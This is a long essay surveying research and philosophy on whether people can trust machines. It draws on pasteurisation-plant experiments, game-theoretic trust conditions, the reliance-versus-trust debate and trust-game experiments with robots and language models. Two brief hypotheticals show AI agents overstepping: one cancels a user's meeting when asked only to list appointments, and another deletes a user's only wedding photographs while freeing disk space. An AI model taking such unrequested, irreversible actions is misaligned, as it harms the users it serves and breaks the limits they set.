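Two arguments support applying theories of trust to machines. The first is that trust depends only on the situation. On this view, trust can arise whenever someone relies on another party, could lose by doing so and cannot be sure what that party will do, whether it is a person, a robot or a milk pump. The second is that people respond to machines socially, whatever they believe about them. Either argument could be right without the other. For example, an operator could trust a pump without feeling any need to be polite to it, and someone could be polite to a chatbot without depending on it.

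### From married couples to a milk plant

Engineers were the first to argue from the situation people face when they work with machines. Lee and See trace the argument to Thomas Sheridan, who suggested in 1975 that trust may shape how people deal with automation as it shapes how they deal with each other. Sheridan was interested in supervisors who watch an automatic process and have to decide when to leave it alone and when to take control.

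Bonnie Muir developed the idea in papers of 1987 and 1994. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how Muir combined Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's account of couples with the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of trust. Barber had divided trust into three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will do their jobs competently, and that they will put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. Muir crossed these with predictability, dependability and faith to make a grid. For example, an operator may expect a pump to work because it has worked all morning (predictability), because she has concluded that it is a good pump (dependability), or because she believes it will cope with conditions it has never run in (faith).

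Other parts of the grid suit a pump less well. One cell contains the expectation that humans and computers are "'good' and 'decent' by nature", and a whole row concerns responsibility. Muir and her colleague Neville Moray expected operators to care more about competence than responsibility, and tested this on a simulated plant for pasteurising milk.

Jieun Lee later rebuilt the simulation. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as output. Cooler milk goes round again, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, either setting the pump by hand or leaving it to an automatic controller.

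In 1996, Muir and Moray reported that operators' ratings of their trust in the pump mostly reflected how competent they thought it was, as the researchers had expected. But the three stages came in the reverse of the order that Rempel and colleagues had proposed for couples. Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Perhaps new operators have to rely on faith because they have no record of the pump's performance to judge by.

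Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of trust from the start, and this generally held in a driving simulator and in another pasteurisation experiment with engineering students. Lee suggests the difference arose because people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but with groups this small it could also be due to chance. These results don't show that trust in machines develops differently from trust in people, because Rempel and colleagues never showed that couples go through the stages in order.

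Couples and operators differed more clearly in what they meant by trust. For couples, faith was the part of trust most closely related to love and happiness. Operators who said they trusted a pump mainly meant that it did its job.

### Faults and self-confidence

John Lee carried out four more pasteurisation experiments under Moray's supervision and reported them in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). When a controller developed a fault, the effect on operators' trust was spread over several trials. Jieun Lee adds that in John Lee's work with Moray, trust began to recover while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. The operators may have learned to work around the fault, as people do with a colleague's known weakness.

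Operators could also do the job themselves, so whether they used the automation did not depend on trust alone. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) summarises Lee and Moray's rule that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the machine. Manual control is the operator's alternative to trusting, like the guaranteed $14 that gave the trustor less reason to send her $10. The more skilled the operator, the better the machine must be before it makes sense for her to hand over the task.

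John Lee used operators' trust, self-confidence and standing bias for or against automation to predict how much they used three automatic controllers. Together these factors accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation, so they resemble the general expectancy that Rotter measured. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review of research for European air traffic management, notes that in Lee's model only the one or two most recent experiences affected an operator's trust during the task.

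Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that the operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when the fault affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Operators who only compared the odds of success would have switched in both cases.

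None of these experiments shows whether people would have treated a human partner the same way. *The dynamics of trust* describes a comparison in which operators of a simulated process could hand tasks to automation or, in an equivalent situation, to a person. Trust was related to how operators allocated tasks in the same way for both, but more weakly for human partners. This is good evidence for the argument from the situation, because changing the trustee changed only the strength of the relation. Dunning's work would also suggest a weaker relation for human partners. If people feel rude about refusing a person, some will hand over a task to someone they do not trust much, which weakens the link between trust and behaviour.

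Operators in John Lee's last experiment also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports Moray's argument that it is rational to check a reliable machine less often, and that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults.

The same review suggests caution about the word "trust", because air traffic controllers seem to think mainly about whether a system works. A warning system for aircraft on conflicting courses went into service in several European control centres in the 1990s, and the reports on it that the review examined do not use the word "trust". When a Dutch survey asked controllers directly, over 60% disagreed with a statement that they did not trust new technology. Controllers can evidently answer a question about trust, but they might not have raised the subject themselves.

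### Wagner's conditions

If trust depends on the situation, a robot should be able to tell from the payoffs whether somebody is in a position to trust. In a 2009 thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the roboticist Alan Wagner proposed conditions for this. Razin and Feigh restate them roughly as follows:

- The trustor is uncertain what the trustee will do, and he cannot act before she does.
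- If she trusts, his choice matters. Honoured trust pays her more than betrayal by at least some set amount.
- If she declines, his choice hardly matters. Her two possible payoffs differ by less than some other set amount.
- Honoured trust is her best outcome and betrayal her worst, with declining in between.
- She believes that the chance of his proving trustworthy is above some threshold.

The two-option trust game meets all the conditions about payoffs, because the trustor gets 20 if the trustee honours the trust, nothing if the trustee betrays it, and 10 if the trustor declines to trust. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four sums does not meet them all, because each player does best, with 40, by defecting while the other cooperates. A robot that applied Wagner's conditions could therefore distinguish the two games without knowing anything about the players' characters.

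Payoffs alone cannot distinguish trust from other gambles. A farmer deciding whether to plant a crop could face the same payoffs as the trustor, with rain in place of an honest trustee. To exclude the weather, a definition of trust has to require that the trustee chooses what to do. An artificial agent does choose, so it meets this requirement, though some philosophers argue that a trustee also needs motives.

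### A driver and her car

Razin and Feigh illustrate the situational approach with a driver who can either switch on her car's self-driving mode or steer herself. These are her payoffs, which include her feelings:

| | Self-driving mode works | Self-driving mode fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver switches it on** | 50 | −100 |
| **Driver steers herself** | −50 | 30 |

She is fairly happy if the car drives well, but a failure is a catastrophe. The −50 is for having an accident while steering and regretting that she did not use a working system. The 30 is her satisfaction when she steers herself and then hears that the system is faulty.

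Dividing the payoffs by 100, the size of the largest, gives the three kinds of control from interdependence theory:

- Own control = 0.5[(0.5 − 1) − (−0.5 + 0.3)] = −0.15
- Partner control = 0.5[(0.5 − 0.5) − (−1 + 0.3)] = 0.35
- Joint control = 0.5[(0.5 + 0.3) − (−1 − 0.5)] = 1.15

Her own control is slightly negative, which means that switching the system on leaves her slightly worse off on average if it is as likely to fail as to work. Joint control is by far the largest of the three because she mainly wants her choice to match the state of the car. Razin and Feigh say a situation involves trust when partner control and joint control are both positive and larger than the trustor's own control. In everyday terms, they explain, someone who can achieve her goal alone has no need to trust.

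To find how reliable the car must be, let *p* be the chance that the system works:

- Switching it on is worth 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 1
- Steering herself is worth −0.5*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 − 0.8*p*
- The two are equal when 2.3*p* = 1.3, so *p* is about .57

Nobody should get into a car that fails four times in ten. The threshold is so low because a catastrophe in the example is only twice as bad as an accident she regrets. If a failure were worth −10,000 instead of −100, the system would have to work about 99% of the time. The threshold depends heavily on payoffs that nobody can measure precisely, which was also Borden's objection about real relationships.

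Gottman's trust index for the driver is 0.5 − 0.15/0.70, or about .29. This is below .50, so on Razin and Feigh's reading the car has to induce her trust. In the standard trust game the index equals 1 minus the break-even probability, but it doesn't here because the driver's payoff from steering herself depends on whether the system works.

This difference exposes a problem with the index. Suppose that steering herself were worth −10 in either case, the average of −50 and 30. The required reliability would be .60 and the index .40. Restoring her regret and satisfaction lowers the required reliability to .57, so the car becomes a slightly better bet. But it also lowers the index to .29, which is supposed to mean that she trusts less freely. The two measures therefore give opposite results for the effect of regret, and only experiments can show which better predicts what drivers do.

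### Testing people and machines together

Razin and Feigh tested their approach in two studies. In the first, they predicted behaviour in games using results from an earlier competition in which 116 students had played 240 games in changing pairs. Each student was paid for one game drawn at random. Razin and Feigh kept only the games in which the trustor risked a loss from betrayal and stood to gain from honoured trust. This left 47 games for fitting their models and 59 for testing them.

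Backward induction alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in trustors' choices and 98% of the variation in trustees'. Models that used the interdependence measures predicted trustors' choices better. The most useful measures were the trust index and how much the trustee gained by honouring trust, so trustors apparently considered their partners' incentives, as Coleman and Hardin would expect. But no machine took part, so the study applies to machines only if people treat them the same way they treat human partners.

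The second study compared the two directly. Sixty people recruited online each read eight of 34 short scenarios, half of them about people and half about machines. In one scenario, a stranger watched someone's luggage. In others, the trustee was a GPS device, a dating app or a robot giving directions during a fire. Each scenario came with a table of payoffs that a computer had generated largely at random. An algorithm decided what the trustee did, even when the trustee was supposed to be a person.

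The models fitted choices about people and choices about machines roughly equally well. One model matched every choice in the data, but a flexible enough model can do this by memorising the 480 choices that sixty people make in eight scenarios each. The models made considerably larger errors when they predicted choices they had not been fitted to. On these choices, most of the rules from game theory did little better than chance, while the interdependence models did somewhat better.

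The similar treatment of people and machines is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most participants said they had paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story. Someone who looks only at the numbers will treat a stranger and a GPS device alike, because the numbers don't distinguish them. The stakes were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose.

Razin and Feigh acknowledge that if people trust strangers out of respect, as Dunning and colleagues argue, trust in robots would need a separate theory. They think one theory can explain trust in both people and robots. Their second study cannot settle the question, because its participants read about an imaginary stranger, whom they could not insult by withholding trust.

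### Does trust need temptation?

Neither Wagner nor Razin and Feigh require the trustee to gain anything by betraying trust. In the driver's example, the manufacturer does better if the car works, so it has no temptation to betray trust. Game theorists would say this is not a trust game. Razin and Feigh reply that real life often lacks temptation too. In seven of their 34 scenarios, the story implied that the trustee would do better by honouring trust.

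Their reply is reasonable if we accept Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. A patient who worries about a surgeon's shaky hands is vulnerable to him even if he has every reason to operate well. But when the trustee faces no temptation, the trustor mostly needs to know whether the trustee can do the job. The operators of the milk plant were asking the same question about their pump. The argument from the situation therefore gives good support for applying the theory to trust in a machine's competence. It gives much weaker support for the claim that the rest of the theory applies to machines, including its accounts of what people conclude from a sacrifice and why they dread betrayal.

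Someone other than the machine may also be tempted to betray a user's trust. Razin and Feigh point out that a person who trusts a robot may be trusting the company that sells it, the engineers who designed it and the laws that regulate them. A carmaker could save money by testing its software less, so a driver may be trusting a company that is tempted to cut corners, even if the car itself has no motives.

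### Computers as social actors

The argument from social responses could fill this gap, because it concerns how people feel and behave towards machines. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University repeated experiments on how people treat one another, but replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, participants rated a computer tutor more highly if they answered on the same computer than if they answered on a different one, just as people are kinder about someone's work when that person is asking. In another, B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different computer.

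Nass and his colleagues summed up these results as "computers are social actors". According to Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, the main finding is that people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers, and judge their personalities, even while recognising that they are machines. Nass and Youngme Moon attributed this to mindlessness. In their account, a computer that uses language or takes turns triggers habits that people learned with each other, and people follow these habits without considering whether they are appropriate. The explanation resembles the idea that people trust strangers in the laboratory because trusting usually works in ordinary life.

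If it is right, Dunning's account of trust as an obligation would apply to machines too, at least in part.

The original effect may not have lasted. In 2023 the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and found that people were no longer polite to them. She suggested that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Yasseri and colleagues cite more recent work that extends the original findings to chatbots, virtual assistants and service robots, and links humanlike design to greater trust and willingness to cooperate. Both results could be true, since a chatbot gives many more social cues than a desktop computer from the 1990s. But if the effect fades with familiarity, people may eventually stop being polite to chatbots too.

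*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* extends the idea to machines that have little personality but whose failure could kill people. It concludes, partly from an experiment, that etiquette matters even there. This can harm operators as well as help them, because a machine's courtesy doesn't show whether it works. Their social instincts can lead them to trust a courteous system more than its record justifies.

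The courtesy seen in the politeness experiments is also very different from trust, because giving a computer a kind rating costs nothing, whereas a trustor can lose money. People may also treat a machine socially in one respect without treating it as an equal. Yasseri and colleagues warn that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. In a trust game, such a person might send money to a program but keep whatever the program sent to her.

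### Robots that decide whether to trust people

A robot can also be the one that trusts. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on robots that judge how far to trust others, which they call artificial trust, and on robots that estimate how far others trust them, which they call natural trust. They began with 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023, of which only 101 contained an experimentally tested mathematical model of trust.

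One example is a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot may come to distrust them with the plates but still trust them with the cutlery, and so offer to carry the plates itself and suggest that they fetch the cutlery.

A person's ability is easier to observe than their benevolence or integrity. *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) proposed how a program might judge all three from a human teammate's behaviour. The program could judge ability from the person's performance, benevolence from whether they help one agent more than others, and integrity from how often they abandon a task or do something other than what they said they would.

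The program would also have to account for what each task requires of the person. In a small preliminary study, two artificial agents asked people for help, and some participants seemed to weigh the effort against the points they could earn. Someone may ignore a request to save effort rather than out of ill will towards the agent. Couples face a similar problem when they try to tell whether a partner acted out of love or convenience. Centeio Jorge and colleagues leave open how a program could observe what a person gives up and gains by doing a task, and they present their proposal as a first step.

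Whether a robot of this kind trusts anyone is debatable. If the plates break, the robot loses nothing and its owner has to buy new ones. It is in a position to trust, in Wagner's sense, only if its designers count the owner's loss as the robot's own. It also won't feel rude about taking the plates away, though its designers could program it to act as if it did. Its attitude to the person is closer to perceived trustworthiness, a judgement of how likely the person is to drop something.

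Such judgements can still be useful to the people involved. Razin and Feigh suggest that a robot could estimate how much a person trusts it, compare this with how much trust it deserves, and tell the person if the two differ. A self-driving car might warn an overconfident driver before it reaches a stretch of road it handles badly.

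## The case that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Several philosophers think people can rely on machines but not trust them. On their view, a person who trusts expects something beyond good performance, such as goodwill or a kept promise, which a machine cannot provide. Operators in the milk-plant experiments who said they trusted a pump mostly meant that it did its job. These philosophers would call that reliance, because a pump's failure can disappoint an operator but not betray her.

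### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference between reliance and trust with a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy from it. They may rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. They trust him only if they also believe he does not want them harmed. Baier described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" or lack of goodwill.

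Baier contrasted this with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used the philosopher's regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because his routine had nothing to do with them. On her account, a machine that has worked perfectly for years can likewise be relied on but not trusted.

But goodwill alone does not make someone trustworthy. In another of Baier's examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He means well, but the parents only asked him to look after their child. An artificial agent can overstep in the same way, such as by cancelling a meeting when its user only wanted a list of her appointments. A user can therefore ask whether an agent keeps within the limits she set, whatever she thinks about its motives.

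According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley held that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. She thought their motives didn't matter. This view is more favourable to machines, because people can keep a commitment without any warmth. But somebody has to make the commitment, and when a language-model assistant produces the words "I'll remind you at six", it is unclear whether it has promised anything.

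Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, follow Hawley and conclude that honesty, which they tie to trust, applies only to AI systems that are appropriately treated as persons. They add that the social role of these systems is unsettled, so it is unclear which norms the systems should follow. Suppose a man notices that a contract gives him 17% of his partner's profits instead of the 16% they agreed. A business partner doesn't have to point this out, but a friend should. It is hard to say whether an AI assistant should meet the standard of a business partner or a friend.

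*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses these ideas to argue against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted the technology itself, as well as its makers, to be trustworthy. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its actions. But he argues that it cannot betray them, because it has no feelings that their trust could affect and cannot be held responsible for what it does. In his view, people can only predict its behavior from its past performance, so he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

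He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it without trusting him.

The general position, as Durán and Pozzi (2025) put it in their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, is that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers variously identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. They give the example of a neural network that reportedly distinguished photographs of criminals from those of other people with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone based on its output would violate that person's rights, however accurate it was. The example shows that accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing factor is goodwill, since a well-meaning judge who sentenced people by the shape of their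 noses would be just as unfair.

### How much the argument excludes

If Ryan is right, much of what game theorists call trust between people is also reliance. The sexist employer is in the same position as a trustee who returns $20 because betrayal carries a $25 fine. The manager at Hambros, who lent £200,000 to a shipowner after weighing the odds, would have relied on him without trusting him, as Williamson already thought. A game theorist could use the word "reliance" for both banks and pumps and change nothing else in the theory. This part of the argument therefore separates trust from reliance, but that division does not match the one between people and machines.

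Basing trust on goodwill does not exclude every possible machine. The philosopher Karen Jones, who holds this view of trust, wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies as having wills. On this view, whether someone can trust a particular system depends on what that system is like.

Ryan limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's assistants do far more kinds of work than the systems he had in mind, but that does not show that they care about anyone. His premise that AI feels nothing is easy to accept for a pump but harder to establish for a language model, because a program trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

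### A gamble on reliability

Game theorists can object to "trust in AI" without mentioning goodwill. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) measures each player's payoffs in a trust game relative to what that player gets if the trustor declines. If the trustee honours her trust, she gains *G* and he gains *Z*. If he betrays it, she loses *R* and he gains *W*. His temptation is *W* − *Z*, which must be greater than zero. In the two-option game, it is 30 − 10, or 20.

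If the trustee is a program that has no use for money, *W* and *Z* are both worth nothing to it, so there is no temptation and, by this definition, no trust game. The trustor's payoffs are the same as before, and she should still send her $10 if the chance of getting $20 back is above .50. But her decision is now a gamble on reliability, because she is estimating whether the program's code returns the money rather than whether someone will resist $20.

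If betrayal pays the trustee $400 instead of $40, the amount he gains by betraying rather than being honest rises from $20 to $380. The truster then has good reason to think a stranger less likely to be honest, but she has no reason to change her estimate for a program that is indifferent to money.

The formula requires only that the trustee's choices follow its payoffs, and some programs meet that condition. A program trained to collect as much as it can will keep the $40, and a larger sum will affect its choices much as it would affect a selfish person's. If the owner keeps whatever the program wins, the owner is also tempted and can write the code to keep the money.

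This objection and Baier's can lead to opposite conclusions. A devoted mother who would gain nothing by harming her child has the goodwill Baier requires but, in game-theoretic terms, no temptation to resist. A program built to maximise its winnings has the temptation but no goodwill. People who agree that machines cannot properly be trusted may therefore disagree about which machines this applies to and why.

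### Trust in the people behind the machine

If a machine cannot be the trustee, people may be trusting someone else. Abbass and colleagues suggest that when a machine fails, people consider its manufacturer untrustworthy. According to Durán and Pozzi, the philosopher Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. These usually include the agent's principal, the person or company it acts for. They may also include a developer that sold the principal the software and a regulator that approved it.

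This view explains why a patient might accept a diagnosis from a program that her hospital runs but refuse one from the same program when her insurer runs it. The code is equally reliable in both cases, but the insurer could save money by finding her healthy. The view also explains why people want an apology or compensation from a company when its software harms them.

Ryan discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani that fits this view. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light, but it refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. He feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice. Any complaint he has is against whoever decided that the car should never run a red light.

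Some writers also think people ought to direct their trust this way. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson warns that companies could escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their systems. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) recommends trusting those who can respond to trust and take responsibility for it, which today's specialised AI systems cannot do. Bryson's concern is reasonable, but trusting an agent need not free its principal from liability. A delivery driver's employer may have to pay for what he breaks, even though customers can trust or distrust the driver himself.

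The view is harder to defend when an agent does something its maker did not intend. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over the actions of a learning machine to take responsibility for them, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Ryan replies that a carmaker cannot disclaim responsibility when its self-driving car crashes because of a faulty decision. Companies have a duty to make their products safe, he argues, and it would be good if this made them more cautious.

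Ryan's reply may settle who should pay, but it doesn't show that the user trusted the company rather than the machine. Suppose a company tests an assistant carefully before selling it. A customer asks the assistant to free some space on her computer, and it deletes the only copy of her wedding photographs. She may still think the company is honest and competent, but refuse to give the assistant access to her files again. Her attitude to the assistant has changed and her attitude to the company has not, so they cannot be the same attitude. Durán and Pozzi raise a similar difficulty about medical systems that adapt as they learn, whose makers may be unable to foresee a misdiagnosis that a patient experiences as a breach of trust.

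The philosopher Philip Nickel offers a compromise. In his account, a doctor who lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery gives it some of her own authority and expects it to work as it should, and the people who built it have a duty to make sure it does. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whom the doctor trusts. Perhaps she needs to judge separately how careful the makers are and how the program behaves. Trust in the people behind a machine explains whom she blames better than it explains what she expects the machine to do next.

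### Trust without goodwill

One reply to the philosophers is that ordinary people do not share their objection. Everett and colleagues accept that trust in AI may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake, but they consider whether people treat AI as something they can trust to be a separate question. In one study, participants thought it made sense to talk about trusting an AI, but not about trusting the moon or the number five. These are easy comparisons, because nobody needs the moon or a number to do anything for them. A more informative study would test whether "I trust the AI" sounds more natural to people than "I trust the brakes".

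Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system is reliable and accurate, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People strongly disapprove of using autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they consider the weapons less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient. Chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they state falsehoods, which is a complaint about sincerity as well as accuracy.

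If people judge machines morally, a theory based only on reliability will predict people's behaviour badly. But moral trust in this sense is a judgement the user makes, and it does not require the machine to have morals. Ryan could accept all this evidence and still say that people are mistaken. People may also be thinking of the principal, the person or organisation the machine acts for. Someone who calls a weapon immoral, for example, may mean the army that uses it.

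A different reply is that trust can rest on known commitments. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) propose that a person trusts an AI model "contractually" if she believes it can keep to a particular contract and accepts the risk that it won't. For example, she may trust a credit-scoring program to predict defaults accurately without trusting it not to discriminate by race. These are separate contracts, so Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone discussing trust in AI should state which contract they mean.

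They call trust warranted if it is caused by the system's actual ability to keep the contract. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look polished. If somebody secretly made its diagnoses worse, she would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted, even if the program happens to be good. Researchers can test for this by measuring people's trust, changing how well the system works, and measuring their trust again.

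The proposal makes trust in AI easier to study, but it probably won't satisfy a follower of Hawley. A program is "trustworthy" in this sense if it can keep the contract, which is closer to ability than to commitment. Jacovi and colleagues say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, so the promise again comes from a person or company. They also concede that trust in automation counts as reliance if the user does not attribute intentions to the automation. On their account, one user could trust a program that another user only relies on.

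*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that reserving trust for agents with goodwill or commitments also limits people's ability to distrust anything else. For Hawley, distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If a face-recognition system cannot have commitments, nobody can distrust it in her sense. A critic of the system could still distrust the police force that uses it, but would need another word for their attitude to the software.

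Economists can study trust in AI without settling whether to call it trust or reliance. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) accepts that the distinction matters in philosophy but uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. He mainly asks whether people's reliance is calibrated, meaning that they rely on a system when it improves their decisions and hold back when it is unreliable, biased or otherwise unsafe. People under-rely if they reject a useful system despite credible evidence that it works, and over-rely if they follow a poor one despite evidence against it.

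Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis for 80% of her patients, while a program is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children. If half of her patients are children, the results are:

- always following the program: (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5% correct
- never following it: 80% correct
- following it only for adults: (95 + 80) / 2 = 87.5% correct

How often a clinician uses a program doesn't show whether her reliance on it is calibrated, because she could follow it for half of her patients and choose the wrong half. Irlenbusch also warns against treating every refusal as a mistake. A defendant may object to an algorithm deciding his sentence, however accurate the algorithm is, because he thinks this is an affront to his dignity.

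### Words and predictions

Part of this dispute is about the word "trust". If one researcher says that an operator trusts her pump and another says that she relies on it, they can still agree about how often she checks it and when she will switch to manual control. No experiment could show which word is right. Evidence that people feel betrayed by machines would not refute Ryan either, since he could call the feeling misplaced, like a fear of harmless spiders.

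The rest of the dispute concerns behaviour. If people draw the philosophers' distinction themselves, they should treat machines and people differently even when the payoffs and the odds are the same. Asking them whom they trust is a poor test of this. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts on advice from either. Three questions provide better tests:

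- **Do people risk as much on a machine as on a person?** If they care only about the payoffs and the odds, they should. If they fear betrayal, or feel that it is rude to refuse someone, they should treat the two differently.
- **Do people return a machine's cooperation?** Someone who believes that a program has neither goodwill nor feelings may see no reason to repay it, unless she thinks of the person or company that would get the money.
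- **Does anything give a machine a reason to honour trust?** Ryan would say that only the people responsible for it can have such a reason. For a game theorist, it is enough that the machine behaves differently when betrayal costs it something, such as future business.

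## Do people risk as much on a machine as on a person?

Suppose a trustor with $10 learns that her partner is a computer program instead of another student. The rules and payoffs stay the same, and the program repays as often as students do. She should send as much as before if her trust depends only on the situation, more if fear of betrayal normally holds her back, and less if she trusts strangers out of politeness or kindness.

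More than one of these may be true of the same person. So if people risk as much on a machine as on a person, they may not care which one they are trusting, or a fear and an obligation may cancel each other out.

### A robot that copies people

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, ran the investment game with 387 people, most of them students. Some trustors played with a human trustee. Others played with a program that the experimenters called a robot, though it had no body. If a trustor sent it $6, it returned an amount picked at random from those that human trustees had returned when sent $6. A third group played with the same program, but another participant, who had no decisions to make, received whatever it kept. The experimenters explained all this to the trustors before they chose.

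| Trustee | Average sent | Trustors who sent nothing | Trustors who sent all $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $6.01 | 13% | 32% |
| Robot alone | $6.11 | 7% | 24% |
| Robot earning for a person | $6.18 | 5% | 19% |

The averages are almost identical. Researchers often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The 10-cent difference between the person and the robot alone gives a *d* of about 0.03. But with groups of 85 and 71 trustors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from people risking about 90 cents less on the robot to risking $1.15 more.

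The three versions correspond closely to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, plain lottery and risky dictator game, in which people demanded much better odds when relying on a person than on chance. Schniter and colleagues found no sign of that premium, but they asked a different question. Their trustors chose how much to risk without knowing the odds, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants named the lowest odds they would accept.

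A human partner may have made some people warier and others more generous, so that the two effects cancelled out. More trustors sent nothing to a person than to either robot, and more sent everything, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal investments for another reason. They think people play partly to find out how cooperative others are, and a program that copies people can show them this as well as a person can.

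However, a trustor who lost money to this machine lost it because an earlier student had been stingy to somebody else. The comparison is a good test of whether people mind being the target of a betrayal, but it provides little evidence about trust in a program that makes its own decisions.

### Anger, gratitude and guilt

After the game, participants rated how strongly they felt various emotions. The more they had earned, the more content and the less frustrated they were, whoever the trustee was. Anger, gratitude and guilt depended more on the partner. Schniter and colleagues measured each link with a standardised slope, which is the number of standard deviations by which an emotion changes when its cause changes by one:

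| Link | Person | Robot alone | Robot earning for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing more of the money sent → anger | .60 | .28 | .42 |
| Getting more back → gratitude | .70 | .42 | .28 |
| Sending more → guilt | −.54 | .00 | −.32 |

People felt less anger at the robot after a loss than they did at a person, and less gratitude to it after a gain. Schniter and colleagues suggest that people may therefore stay longer with an unreliable robot than with an unreliable person, but form a stronger partnership with a person who always repays than with a robot that does.

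The guilt ratings are hard to reconcile with the view that people trust strangers to avoid feeling bad. Trustors who sent little felt guilty if a person lost out as a result, but not if the robot was playing alone. Yet trustors sent the robot as much as they sent people, even though they could have kept their $10 from it without feeling guilty. Either guilt had little effect on the amount, or something else offset its absence, such as relief at not having to fear betrayal. Participants also rated their emotions only after seeing the outcome of the game, so the ratings may not reflect what they felt when they chose.

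Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, found that people trusted a machine more than human trustees, although both repaid with the same probability. Replacing the person with the machine did not change what trustors believed about trustees' behaviour or their attitude to ambiguity (how much they minded not knowing the odds), and the difference in trust remained after controlling for both. While trustors were deciding, software that classifies facial expressions detected more anger towards human trustees than towards the machine.

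This anger came before the trustee had done anything, which suggests that the prospect of betrayal may affect the decision to trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's evidence about anger had left that question open. However, a frown can also be a sign of concentration.

The control for ambiguity is important because what looks like betrayal aversion may be a dislike of ambiguity. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, identify social ambiguity, a non-strategic component of uncertainty about other people. A trustor may dislike odds that depend on human behaviour more than the odds of a draw from an urn, even if nobody could betray her. Comparing a person with a machine that copies people largely avoids this problem, because human behaviour determines the odds in both cases.

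In experiments with similar designs, Delle Foglie and colleagues found that people risked more on a machine than on a person, while Schniter and colleagues found that they risked equal amounts on both. These results are compatible because Schniter's experiment was too small to rule out a moderate preference for the robot.

### A language model that decides for someone else

The largest experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. Of its 3,552 online participants, 2,905 played five games in pairs and the rest tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. In the trust game, both players started with 5 units of experimental money. The trustor could send 2, which became 6, and the trustee could return any part of that. In some cases ChatGPT made the trustee's decision, but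 the human trustee still received the earnings.

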